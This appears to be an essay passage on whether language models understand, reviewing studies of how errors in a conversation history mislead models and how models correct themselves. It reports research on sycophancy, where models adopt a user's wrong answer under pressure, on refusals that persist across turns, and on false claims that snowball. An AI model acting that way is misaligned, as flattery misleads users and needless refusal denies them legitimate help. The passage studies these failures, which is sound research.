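The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one component of the setup, as a processor is one component of a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle responded that if he memorized the rulebook and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders answer that his memory would then contain a second system that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't. Proponents of the robot reply accept that symbols alone are not enough and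 propose connecting the room to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causes in the world. Searle replied that the cameras would only deliver more symbols.

If Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds, it applies equally to every program, regardless of test scores, so it gives no reason to explain a particular recovery by surface heuristics rather than sensitivity to content. One rulebook might contain a procedure for multiplying any two numbers, and another only a rule to distrust answers in unfamiliar handwriting. Searle would understand no Chinese with either. But the room with the first rulebook would reject the wrong answer, 428, in any handwriting, which is an important difference in the functional sense of understanding.

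The philosopher Ned Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) bears more directly on recovery, because it concerns how a system arrives at its replies. Block defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence. In a later essay, Block points out that the same series of motions might be a throw or a dance to get the ants off, depending on what causes it.

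Block's main example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking it up. Its programmers have written and stored every sensible conversation of, say, an hour. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly what both sides have typed so far and prints the next line. It passes any test that fits into an hour. It also handles corrupted histories without multiplying anything, because the programmers foresaw a transcript with "17 × 24 = 428" and stored the reply 408. Block concludes that the intelligence is the programmers' and that the machine has none.

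One reply is that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault after all, because the machine only repeats what others have supplied. On this view, it is like a suitor reciting lines that a friend whispers to him, and a person who knew about the friend wouldn't count the lines as the suitor's own. A more practical reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block needs only a possible machine to make his point about the concept of intelligence, but an explanation of a real model's behaviour has to be consistent with the model's limited size.

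A model could look up 17 × 24 in a memorized table, but it could not store the products of all six-digit numbers. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, and so about 4 × 10¹¹ different pairs to multiply. Each product takes about 40 bits to write down, so the whole table would take 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹² bits in total, a tenth of that, and those bits also have to support everything else it does. If such a model multiplied six-digit numbers reliably, it would have to be calculating at least some of the products.

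Block's argument thus shows that behaviour alone can't prove understanding. Behaviour can still be evidence, because the number of cases that a real system gets right limits how it could be producing the answers. All five routes need little enough memory and compute for a real model to use, which makes them more serious alternatives to the understanding hypothesis than a table that no computer could hold.

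### Whether the contrast is a false one

Some writers reject the opposition between pattern matching and understanding that the case against understanding has so far relied on. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, granted that language models are in a sense pattern matchers, and even lookup tables, but objected to calling them "just" pattern matchers. That word suggests that a model relies on rote memory and fails on new cases, which are separate claims that need their own evidence.

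Grunewald cited a study of a Google model that solved about half the problems in a difficult mathematics collection. The researchers searched the training data for the 100 problems on which the model did best and found no trace of them. When they changed the wording and numbers in the problems, the model did no worse. Its solutions also didn't resemble the published ones, except on problems with very short answers. Whatever patterns the model had learned applied beyond the examples it had seen.

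Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, take the objection further. They replaced most or all of the content words in English passages with made-up strings unrelated to the original words, but kept the word order, the grammatical endings and small words such as "the" and "with". They then asked models to translate the result into ordinary English. Within a longer passage of such text, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

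One passage explained that federal law in the United States takes priority over state law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, restored the explanation almost completely, but its example was about cigarette labels instead of medical devices. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, did nearly as well when every content word was replaced with "BLANK", and even named Massachusetts, the state in the original. The passage came from a published paper, so the models may have partly remembered it. But Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas point out that no model mentioned hearing aids, the subject of the Massachusetts law, which suggests that the models were reconstructing the text rather than recalling it whole.

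To rule out memory, the researchers also used texts too recent for any training set. Gemini was given a sports article published on the day of the test, with its numbers left in place. The numbers helped it correctly infer American football, "88 receptions for 884 yards" and a one-year deal for $12 million, but it named the wrong teams. A Reddit post asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, but OpenAI's o3 produced a worried question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe. After the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 wrote about a Dutch smoked beef found among the sandwich meats, which is very close to the original.

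Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is "a key ingredient" of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They compare the models' performance with the way people use context to read blurred or misspelled words. Most of their evidence consists of selected examples, and the full results are still to come. But the examples do show that "pattern" can mean something much more abstract than which words tend to occur together, because the made-up words in them had never occurred with any other words.

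A model with this ability can still get the details wrong. In the sports article, the player had a good season after seven years of "relative mediocrity", but Gemini's version gave him earlier seasons of "steady growth", which fits the sentence but nearly reverses its meaning. The structure of a text limits what it is likely to be about, but many false details fit the structure as well as the true ones do. From "BLANK × BLANK = BLANK", a model can infer that the last blank is a product, but not which product. Restoring a garbled turn by filling the gap with something plausible is therefore different from rejecting a false turn, where the model has to discard something plausible because it isn't true.

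### Which patterns a model uses

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, accept that nearly everything a language model does counts as pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough, and ask what kinds of pattern the models use. They argue against a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that superficial regularities, such as which symbols tend to follow which, are enough to explain a model's output. To test this view, they described to models invented languages whose correct sentences look nothing like ordinary text, and gave no examples of correct output. A model that relied on familiar sequences would go wrong, so success would require using what the instructions mean.

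They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. One group of tasks is especially relevant to corrupted histories, because it separates the presence of text in the prompt from the use that the model should make of it. In the first task, the model wrote an ordinary story. In the second, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English but still requested an ordinary story. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and requested a story in that language. For three of the models, Zimmerman and colleagues removed explanations and other extra text from the outputs and measured what share of the letter pairs came from the list. The median shares were:

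| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen with reasoning | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary story, no list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary story, list in the prompt | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Story in the new language | 56.6% | 62.9% | 70.7% |

The last two rows differ enormously, which they would not if models simply repeated whatever they had read. The effect of the list therefore depended on how the model was instructed to use it. A model that recovers from 428 needs a comparable ability, because it has to read the figure in the transcript without using it. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions here explicitly stated how to treat the letter pairs, whereas nothing in a corrupted history labels 428 as false. The prompts also differed in more than the role of the list, and exposure alone had a small effect on every model.

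In a second group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb in a text and mark the added verb with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the original, every model chose verbs that were less similar to the originals. This goes against one of the strongest regularities in ordinary text, which is that neighbouring words tend to be related.

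The hardest tasks required translation between invented systems under about 15 rules at once. In one, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future tense in the second, so copying the endings would give the wrong meaning. All the models came closer to the correct answers than random strings did, but a model could do that by repeating fragments of the prompt in a sensible order. The exact matches that Qwen occasionally produced when it reasoned in writing are much better evidence. In a version where the answers were mainly digits and punctuation and shared no symbols with the prompt, Qwen's median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

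Llama, the only model in the group not trained to follow instructions, was also the weakest on the stories. Its use of the rare pairs in the new language was not reliably higher than when it had only seen the list. Zimmerman and colleagues present the results as proof that some models sometimes act on the meaning of an instruction, but they don't claim that the models understand as humans do. They looked only at outputs, so they can't identify the internal process. All the models they tested are well behind current ones, so the successes are more informative than the failures.

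The results count against the idea that a language model can respond only to surface features. They don't show that it responds to content on any particular occasion, and the sharp drop when familiar symbols were unavailable suggests that surface form still mattered a great deal. The model matches patterns in either case, so asking whether it does so can't settle the open question of whether its recovery depends on the content of the history or its surface form.

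## Why models tend to follow errors in the history

A model that correctly answers 408 for 17 × 24 in a fresh conversation may still build on the wrong answer, 428, if it is already in the transcript. Such failures are relevant to the understanding hypothesis, but they have at least two possible causes. The model may be unable to tell that the text is wrong, or it may be prevented from using what it knows.

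### Where the pull comes from

Language models learn to predict the next token from texts that tend to be consistent. A report that spells a name one way on the first page will probably spell it the same way on the second. A worksheet with several wrong sums will probably contain more. To predict well, a model has to infer the quality of a text as well as its subject.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 99% of worksheets come from careful pupils, who get 1% of their sums wrong, and 1% come from careless pupils, who get 30% wrong. Before seeing any answers, a predictor should expect the next sum to be wrong with probability

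0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.30 ≈ 1.3%

A careless pupil is 30 times as likely as a careful one to make an error. After one wrong answer, the odds that the pupil is careful fall from 99:1 to 3.3:1, and the expected error rate rises to about 8%. A second wrong answer in a row raises it to about 27%. This predictor can do arithmetic, since it has to recognize the wrong answers as wrong, and its forecast is sound. The forecast causes mistakes only if the predictor also has to write the next answer. A model can therefore follow errors even if it recognizes them, although it could also follow them by simply copying.

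Learning from examples in the prompt also makes models more likely to follow errors in the history. A model can often continue a pattern from a few solved cases in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels in the examples, so that, for instance, positive film reviews were labelled "negative". Small models largely ignored the flipped labels and relied on the words' ordinary meaning. Large models were better at following the flipped labels, even though this meant overriding what they had learned in training.

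The skill in that experiment was following odd text, and the same skill lets a model go along with a user who stipulates that 17 × 24 is 428 for a puzzle. But a transcript's format doesn't distinguish examples to imitate from mistakes to avoid. Later work has found that this causes problems even as models grow. They get better at using the context, but not reliably better at ignoring the parts of it that are wrong.

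### Conversations that go wrong by themselves

A conversation history can mislead a model even when nobody has planted an error in it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further detail per turn. Another language model played the user.

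Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released by spring 2025. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models performed on average 39% worse when an instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instruction lost little of its content, since models kept about 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

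To see what had gone wrong, the researchers ran each conversation ten times and scored the results from 0 to 100. They defined two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, a model's best and worst runs typically differed by about 50 points. The models could still do most of the tasks, but success depended heavily on how each conversation went. Even with most of the randomness in the models' word choice turned off, unreliability remained at around 30 points.

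Laban and colleagues trace the failures partly to premature answers. Models filled in missing details with guesses, proposed a full solution, and then relied on that solution when the real details arrived. The split conversations also made the task harder in another way, because the model had to collect information from several turns. A follow-up experiment on four of the tasks reduces this problem by having the user restate everything in a final message:

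| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Spread over turns, then all restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message contains the same information in the first and last rows. With the old conversation above it, GPT-4o mini scored about 18 points lower and GPT-4o about 14 points lower. These differences are a better estimate of the history's effect than the 39% figure, though they cover only two models, both from 2024.

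### Errors that lead to more errors

Laban and colleagues let the models make their own mistakes, so they could not control how many a history contained. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) controlled this number in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

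Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To test whether length alone explained this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, which is the effect of length, and it fell further when the history contained more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model tends to make more errors after reading its own earlier errors, or errors that appear under its name.

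The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that reads an incorrect total of 428 and answers 438 when asked to add 10 is therefore scored as correct. This means that self-conditioning is a rise in new errors, not the carrying forward of an old one. It also undermines the assumption of a constant error rate in LeCun's formula and in the two-state model of recovery, because the chance of a new error depends on earlier errors.

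Larger models were more accurate over long histories but no less affected by errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning both come from the tendency to produce the most likely continuation, and that larger models are better at this. They relate self-conditioning to hallucination snowballing, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2023, in which a model makes a false claim and then makes more false claims to support it.

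Sinha and colleagues got a different result when they tested Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled. These models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and their developers had used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve that reasoning. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect.

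Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training by reward may push a model towards getting the task right and away from continuing the text. And because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, the model may approach each new turn more independently. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer back to their previous answers. The models seem to be ignoring the assistant's turns rather than detecting errors in them, which is one way a system could recover without understanding. A model can do this task without its earlier answers because the dictionary and all the user's words are still in the transcript.

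That may also explain why reasoning gave no such protection in the split conversations. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, deteriorated about as much as the others. Every turn of the running-total task contains all the information needed for a fresh calculation, but the early turns of a split conversation don't, so more reasoning can lead to more guessing. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

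### Habits that persist from turn to turn

Similar persistence appears outside arithmetic. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three behaviours: answering factual questions wrongly, refusing requests, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. They simulated conversations in which each question resembled the one before, and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour. They treated the conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

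Their measure adds the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

trace = P(present | present) + P(absent | absent)

If the last turn made no difference, the trace would be 1. Subtracting 1 gives the difference that the last turn makes to the chance of the behaviour, P(present | present) − P(present | absent). Averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the results were:

| Behaviour and test set | Chance after a turn with it | Chance after a turn without it |
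| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer (TriviaQA) | 44% | 32% |
| Wrong answer (Natural Questions) | 74% | 62% |
| Sycophancy, user's answer wrong | 25% | 11% |
| Sycophancy, user's answer right | 55% | 23% |
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 90% | 33% |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 89% | 30% |

Some of this persistence may arise because neighbouring questions on the same obscure subject are all likely to be hard, so consecutive wrong answers need not mean that the first influenced the second. The effect weakened when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, but shuffling removes both the continuity of topic and the similarity in difficulty, so either could explain the change. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues is stronger evidence that earlier errors influence later answers, because they set the error rate in the history themselves.

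Simhi and colleagues also examined the internal states of the three open models. They recorded the state at the first token of each answer, averaged the states for turns with and without a behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusal, between 15 and 28 for sycophancy, and only between 6 and 14 for wrong answers. Behaviours with wider angles also tended to persist more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The researchers describe this as a geometric trap, in which a model that changes its behaviour when the two states are far apart has to make a large turn and often stops part of the way. The correlation doesn't establish that the angle causes the persistence. The small angle for wrong answers suggests that right and wrong answers have similar internal states at the first token, although averaging over many kinds of mistake could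 hide a difference.

Simhi and colleagues report that the persistence extends beyond small open models. They found largely similar patterns in the outputs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose internal states outsiders can't examine.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted specific wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns. The user asks a question, the assistant turn gives a wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again, sometimes after several rounds of this. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37%. When the user suggested the wrong answer instead, it fell by 39%.

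Nam and colleagues tested seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on difficult four-option science questions, planting a wrong option chosen at random. If a model's errors were unrelated to the planted option, about a third of its wrong answers would match it. For Gemma 2 9B, the share was 70% after two planted answers, 90% after five and 99% after ten. Because the planted options were random, many were mistakes the model would have been unlikely to make by itself.

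The set-up is a little unnatural. A person who hears the same question five times would probably conclude that the earlier answers were unsatisfactory. The models mostly became more certain of those answers, so they did not draw the same conclusion from the repetition.

### What restores the right answer

Even when the transcript causes an error, a later correction in the transcript may not fix it. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this on seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from generations released in 2023 and 2024. A user asks a multiple-choice question and then insists, with growing force, on a wrong answer. In one example, the model correctly says that toads are technically frogs, the user insists that they are different species, and the model switches to that answer. The user then asks the model to ignore the earlier claim and answer from factual knowledge,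 but it repeats the wrong answer.

Shnaidman tested seven models on 500 questions from each of two test sets and compared their answer probabilities with those in a clean conversation. He counted each of the 14 model-test set pairs as restored only if it met five criteria, including that the probability of the wrong answer was within 2.5 percentage points of its clean value.

| What happens after the pressure | Restored, out of 14 |
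| --- | --- |
| The user asks the model to ignore it | 2 |
| The user retracts the false claim | 2 |
| A system message warns about the claim | 2 |
| The user asks the model to verify its answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task replaces the history | 12 |
| The experimenter removes all the turns with pressure | 14 |

The strict criteria make the retractions look less effective than they sometimes were. For Qwen2.5-14B on the TruthfulQA test set, the average probability of the wrong answer was 8% in a clean conversation, 93% under pressure and 11% after a request to ignore the pressure. This narrowly fails the criteria, even though the request reversed most of the increase. Mistral 7B clearly failed on the harder MMLU-Pro set, where the probabilities were 9%, 92% and 75%. Of the questions that Mistral had answered correctly in a clean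 conversation, it got 80% wrong after the pressure and the request to ignore it.

Removing all the turns is almost certain to work, because the remaining transcript is very close to the clean one. Partial removal is more informative. In five combinations with large effects, the wrong answer's probability averaged 46 points above its clean value with the full history, 41 points with the most forceful turn removed, and 28 points with only the mildest turn left. It returned to normal when no turns were left. A single mild suggestion therefore had a considerable effect, even though the user had asked the model to disregard it.

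Shnaidman also changed the letters of the options after the pressure. Models chose the old letter at about the rate expected by chance but continued to favour the text of the wrong answer under its new letter. So the content of the claim influenced them, not just its label. A model can evidently respond to the content of a claim without being sensitive to whether it is true. The transcripts also contained the model's own wrong answers under pressure, so the experiment can't separate the user's influence from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own answers.

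When Shnaidman kept the whole history but added a block of trusted evidence, average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. However, he built the evidence from the test sets' reference answers, so the model could often succeed by simply following the evidence instead of the history.

### Why a retraction leaves the old claim in place

The design of transformers, the type of network behind current chat models, helps explain why deleting a claim works better than retracting it. A transformer's internal representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A later sentence such as "I was wrong" therefore can't change how the network has represented the earlier claim. It can only add information that may counteract the claim.

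*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) traced this weighing in eight open models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the conversations it used, a user looks for services such as hotels or restaurants and sometimes changes a detail, so the old value is outdated but was never false. A simple classifier reading the network's internal state at each mention could tell which of two values the user had given. It was right in about 87 to 90% of cases for the old value and 89 to 94% for the new one, compared with 50% for guessing. But a classifier reading the state at the point where the model was about to act could hardly tell which of the two values now applied.

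Information that can be read from a network may not affect its output, so Dokme and Heck blocked the network's access to the place where the old value appeared. They measured how much this changed the difference in log probability between the old and new values. Blocking lowered support for the old value by an average of 14.7 units when that value was still valid, and by 6.3 units when the user had since replaced it. A drop of 6.3 units still changes the relative odds by a factor of about 550, so the update had weakened the old value's influence without removing it. Four turns later, four of the eight models still depended more on the original mention of the old value than on the original mention of the new one.

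The difference between 14.7 and 6.3 is evidence that the models took the update into account, since the old value and its position were the same in both cases. But the models did not choose the right value consistently. In the most demanding behavioural test, a model had to choose correctly in both of two nearly identical conversations, and success ranged from 3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

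Deleting text also has drawbacks, because the history contains things the model needs. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and shortened the history before asking a model for the next reply. They tested three open reasoning models and GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. Replacing each earlier assistant turn with a one-sentence summary often produced replies at least as good as those produced with the full history. Removing the assistant's turns entirely reduced quality modestly, and removing everything except the current message reduced it a lot.

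In one of their examples, a user who has received code for one method of plotting data asks for another, t-SNE. The model carries over a setting from the earlier code that suited only the old method, which introduces a bug. When the earlier code is removed from the history, the model writes correct code. But about 36% of the later messages in these conversations made sense without any history, which partly explains why shortening the history did so little harm. Shortening it would do more harm in a conversation where the user keeps referring to what the assistant wrote.

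Nam and colleagues changed the model instead of the transcript, training three small models by reward on questions whose histories contained planted errors. On the difficult science questions, with three wrong answers in the history, the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B rose from 4% to 34%, while ordinary training by reward left it at 4%. The 34% is suspiciously close to the one in three that a model would get right by always rejecting the planted option and guessing among the other three. In a separate test without planted errors, the trained model got only 14% right on its first attempt. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the trained model did better with wrong answers in the history than without them, so it probably learned something about where wrong answers appear. A model that relied on this would also reject a correct answer in the history.

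### Missing knowledge or overridden knowledge

These failures can count as evidence against understanding. A model that answers a question correctly when asked it alone but incorrectly after reading a false claim does not meet the functional standard, at least for that question. Ryle's test, readiness to detect lapses, supports the same conclusion, because knowing the right answer isn't enough if the model doesn't apply it to the text it is reading.

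The alternative reading is that the knowledge is present but something overrides it. Laban and colleagues' best runs support the view that the knowledge is present, as does the recovery of Shnaidman's models once the misleading turns were gone. Dokme and Heck give more direct evidence that something overrides it. They examined 687 cases in which a Qwen model left a required detail out of a database query. In 197 of them, their measurements indicated that the model had the detail available and did not favour a competing value. This matches Beckmann and Queloz's account, in which a cruder mechanism in a network can override a sound one.

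But a model can have the knowledge to expose an error without noticing the error. It may be able to calculate 408 and yet never compare it with 428. In that case, it has made no judgement of the transcript that could be overridden. Deleting the false figure can't show whether the model overrode a judgement or never made one, because it would be expected to answer correctly afterwards either way. Dokme and Heck did find competing information inside the network, but it concerned which of a user's wishes was current, and a model can track that without judging whether anything is true.

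If a model checks the history against its own knowledge, it should follow errors less often on problems that it can reliably solve alone. Nam and colleagues tested this by correlating a model's accuracy on each problem with and without wrong answers in the history. They describe the correlation as weak, which is true for GPT-4.1, at 0.13 after two wrong assistant answers. In the seven small models, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 and mostly shrank with further repetition. But it was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These higher values fit the idea that models follow errors less on problems they can solve, although problems that a model can't solve either way would also produce a correlation. The low values are harder to reconcile with regular checking, because they mean that success in a fresh conversation is a poor predictor of success in a corrupted one.

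The evidence against regular checking is thus clearest for the small open models and GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. The evidence on stronger models is more limited. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most recent closed models in these experiments, each appeared in only one study, and companies have since released considerably more capable models. Better performance by a newer model also doesn't necessarily support the understanding hypothesis. The Qwen3 models with thinking enabled were unaffected by wrong totals in the history, but apparently because they never used those totals.

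## Correcting an error in the model's own turn and in the user's

A model that builds on the wrong answer, 428, may be unable to work out the product, or it may be able to but not do it. Moving the error into the user's message helps to tell which. If the model corrects the user, it can reach 408 despite seeing the error, so inability can't explain why it doesn't correct the same error in its own turn. Tsui built Self-Correction Bench around this comparison.

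### One error in two places

Tsui ran every test item twice, once with the error at the end of the user's message and once with the error inserted at the start of the model's own reply. The easiest of his three test sets has 286 questions such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer, such as C. The other two contain 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply reached the right answer.

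Tsui tested 14 open models, with sizes from 7 billion parameters to several hundred billion. All were ordinary chat models or ran with thinking switched off. Their average accuracy was:

| Test set | Error in the user's message | Error in the assistant turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% |

To put the gap into one number, Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

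blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80 of 100 problems when the user makes the error, and on 28 when the error is in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 0.65. It reached the right answer on at least 52 of the problems only when the error was the user's. A blind spot of 0 means the model did equally well in both cases, and a negative value means it did better with errors in its own turn.

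Across the 14 models and three test sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui found a similar average, 62.8%, on puzzles outside mathematics. In one type of puzzle, the model has to track objects that people swap with each other. Qwen3-14B solved 99.6% of these puzzles when the error was in the user's message, but only 9.6% when it was in the model's own turn.

Few closed models allow prefills, so Tsui could test only two, both now old. The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in its own turn.

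The models had not made any of these errors themselves, so Tsui also collected errors that a model had made and left uncorrected in its own answers. He then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the collection. The samples were small, with between 76 and 274 errors each.

The contrast with the first table is large because planted errors are usually in problems the model can solve, while its own errors are concentrated on problems it can't solve, where changing the label doesn't help. Tsui therefore treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on how often the model had the knowledge to catch its mistake, and says the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) describes a related selection effect. Two weaker models corrected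 their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model avoided the easy mistakes and made only "deeper" ones.

### What changes with the label

Moving the error from the user's message to the model's own turn changes both who states it and whether the model has to write more. The model has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop when its own turn already contains a complete answer. In Tsui's example, the next token the model produces after "The answer is 3" is the one that ends the turn.

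Some errors seem to go uncorrected because the model stops writing, rather than because it fails to recognize them. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4% of the trivial errors in its own turn but 25.4% of those in the harder mathematics. The model is unlikely to have found the errors in advanced problems easier to recognize than 1 + 1 = 3. It probably stopped more often after the trivial errors because the answer was short and already finished. However, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn, so a finished answer doesn't make every model stop.

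Tsui limits his claims to "conversational role rather than authorship" because the role label and the position in the dialogue change together. The experiment by Nam and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when the model cannot simply stop, because their user asked the question again after the planted answer. Models lost about as much accuracy when the assistant had given the wrong answer as when the user had suggested it, so the label hardly mattered in that setting. The comparison with Tsui's results is loose because the models and tasks were different.

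This limits what we can infer from the blind spot about the multiplication example, where the line with 428 is in an earlier turn and the user has since asked for something new. Tsui's experiment most closely resembles the case where a model has just written 428 and can still correct it in the same turn.

### A word, some training and a push inside the network

Tsui found three interventions that make models correct more of the errors in their own turns. The simplest is to add the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on the trivial questions, from 18.3% to 79.6% on school mathematics and from 20.0% to 50.4% on the harder problems. "However" worked nearly as well on the trivial questions but less well on school mathematics, where accuracy rose to 60.2%.

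"Wait" contains no information about 17 × 24, so the model already had what it needed to get the right answer. The word also keeps the model from stopping, which may explain much of its effect on the trivial questions. But "However" keeps the model going too, and the 19-point gap between the two words on school mathematics suggests that the choice of word also matters.

For the second intervention, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which means that he trained the finished model a little further. He used 5,306 examples of written reasoning containing corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%:

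| Test set | User's message, before → after | Assistant turn, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 83% → 9% |
| School mathematics | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97% → 35% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 89% → 21% |

The improvement is real, but the fall in the blind spot overstates it on the first two sets because the model also got worse at correcting the user. If accuracy on user errors had not changed, the blind spot on the trivial questions would have fallen to 22% instead of 9%.

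More than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model can't have learned from them how to solve the test problems. It must have learned something more general, such as when to go back over what it has written.

The third intervention changes the network's activity directly and leaves the text the same. Tsui recorded the internal state at the last token of each error, once with the error in the assistant turn and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two states is a direction in the space of possible states, which he calls the conversational-role direction. While the model was processing an error in its own turn, he pushed its state along this direction, towards the state it would have had if the error had been in the user's message.

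For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equally large push in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Tsui had computed the direction from the school problems, but it also raised accuracy on the trivial questions, from 13.6% to 48.6%. At the same strength, Qwen2.5 7B improved less on school mathematics, from 19.0% to 31.4%, and showed no clear change on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was already small. Steering thus causes some corrections, but the models stayed well below their accuracy when the error was actually in the user's message.

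As a side effect at higher strength, Llama sometimes produced the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting the error, as if the user had just finished speaking. The direction may therefore encode the point in the dialogue as much as whose words the model is reading.

Tsui also found that "Wait" moves the internal state almost not at all along this direction, although the word corrected more errors than steering did. So there are at least two largely separate ways to start a correction. He suggests that "Wait" works through an association learned from the original training text, where such words tend to come before a second look.

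### A mathematical account that doesn't fit

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a formal explanation in July 2026. They treat an error as a small disturbance of the network's internal state and describe each step of writing as a matrix that stretches or shrinks it. The product of these matrices has a spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, which determines whether a disturbance fades when the product acts on it repeatedly. According to their main theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, so that errors persist. They add that a correction marker works if its relative effect on the state, κ, is greater than

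κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

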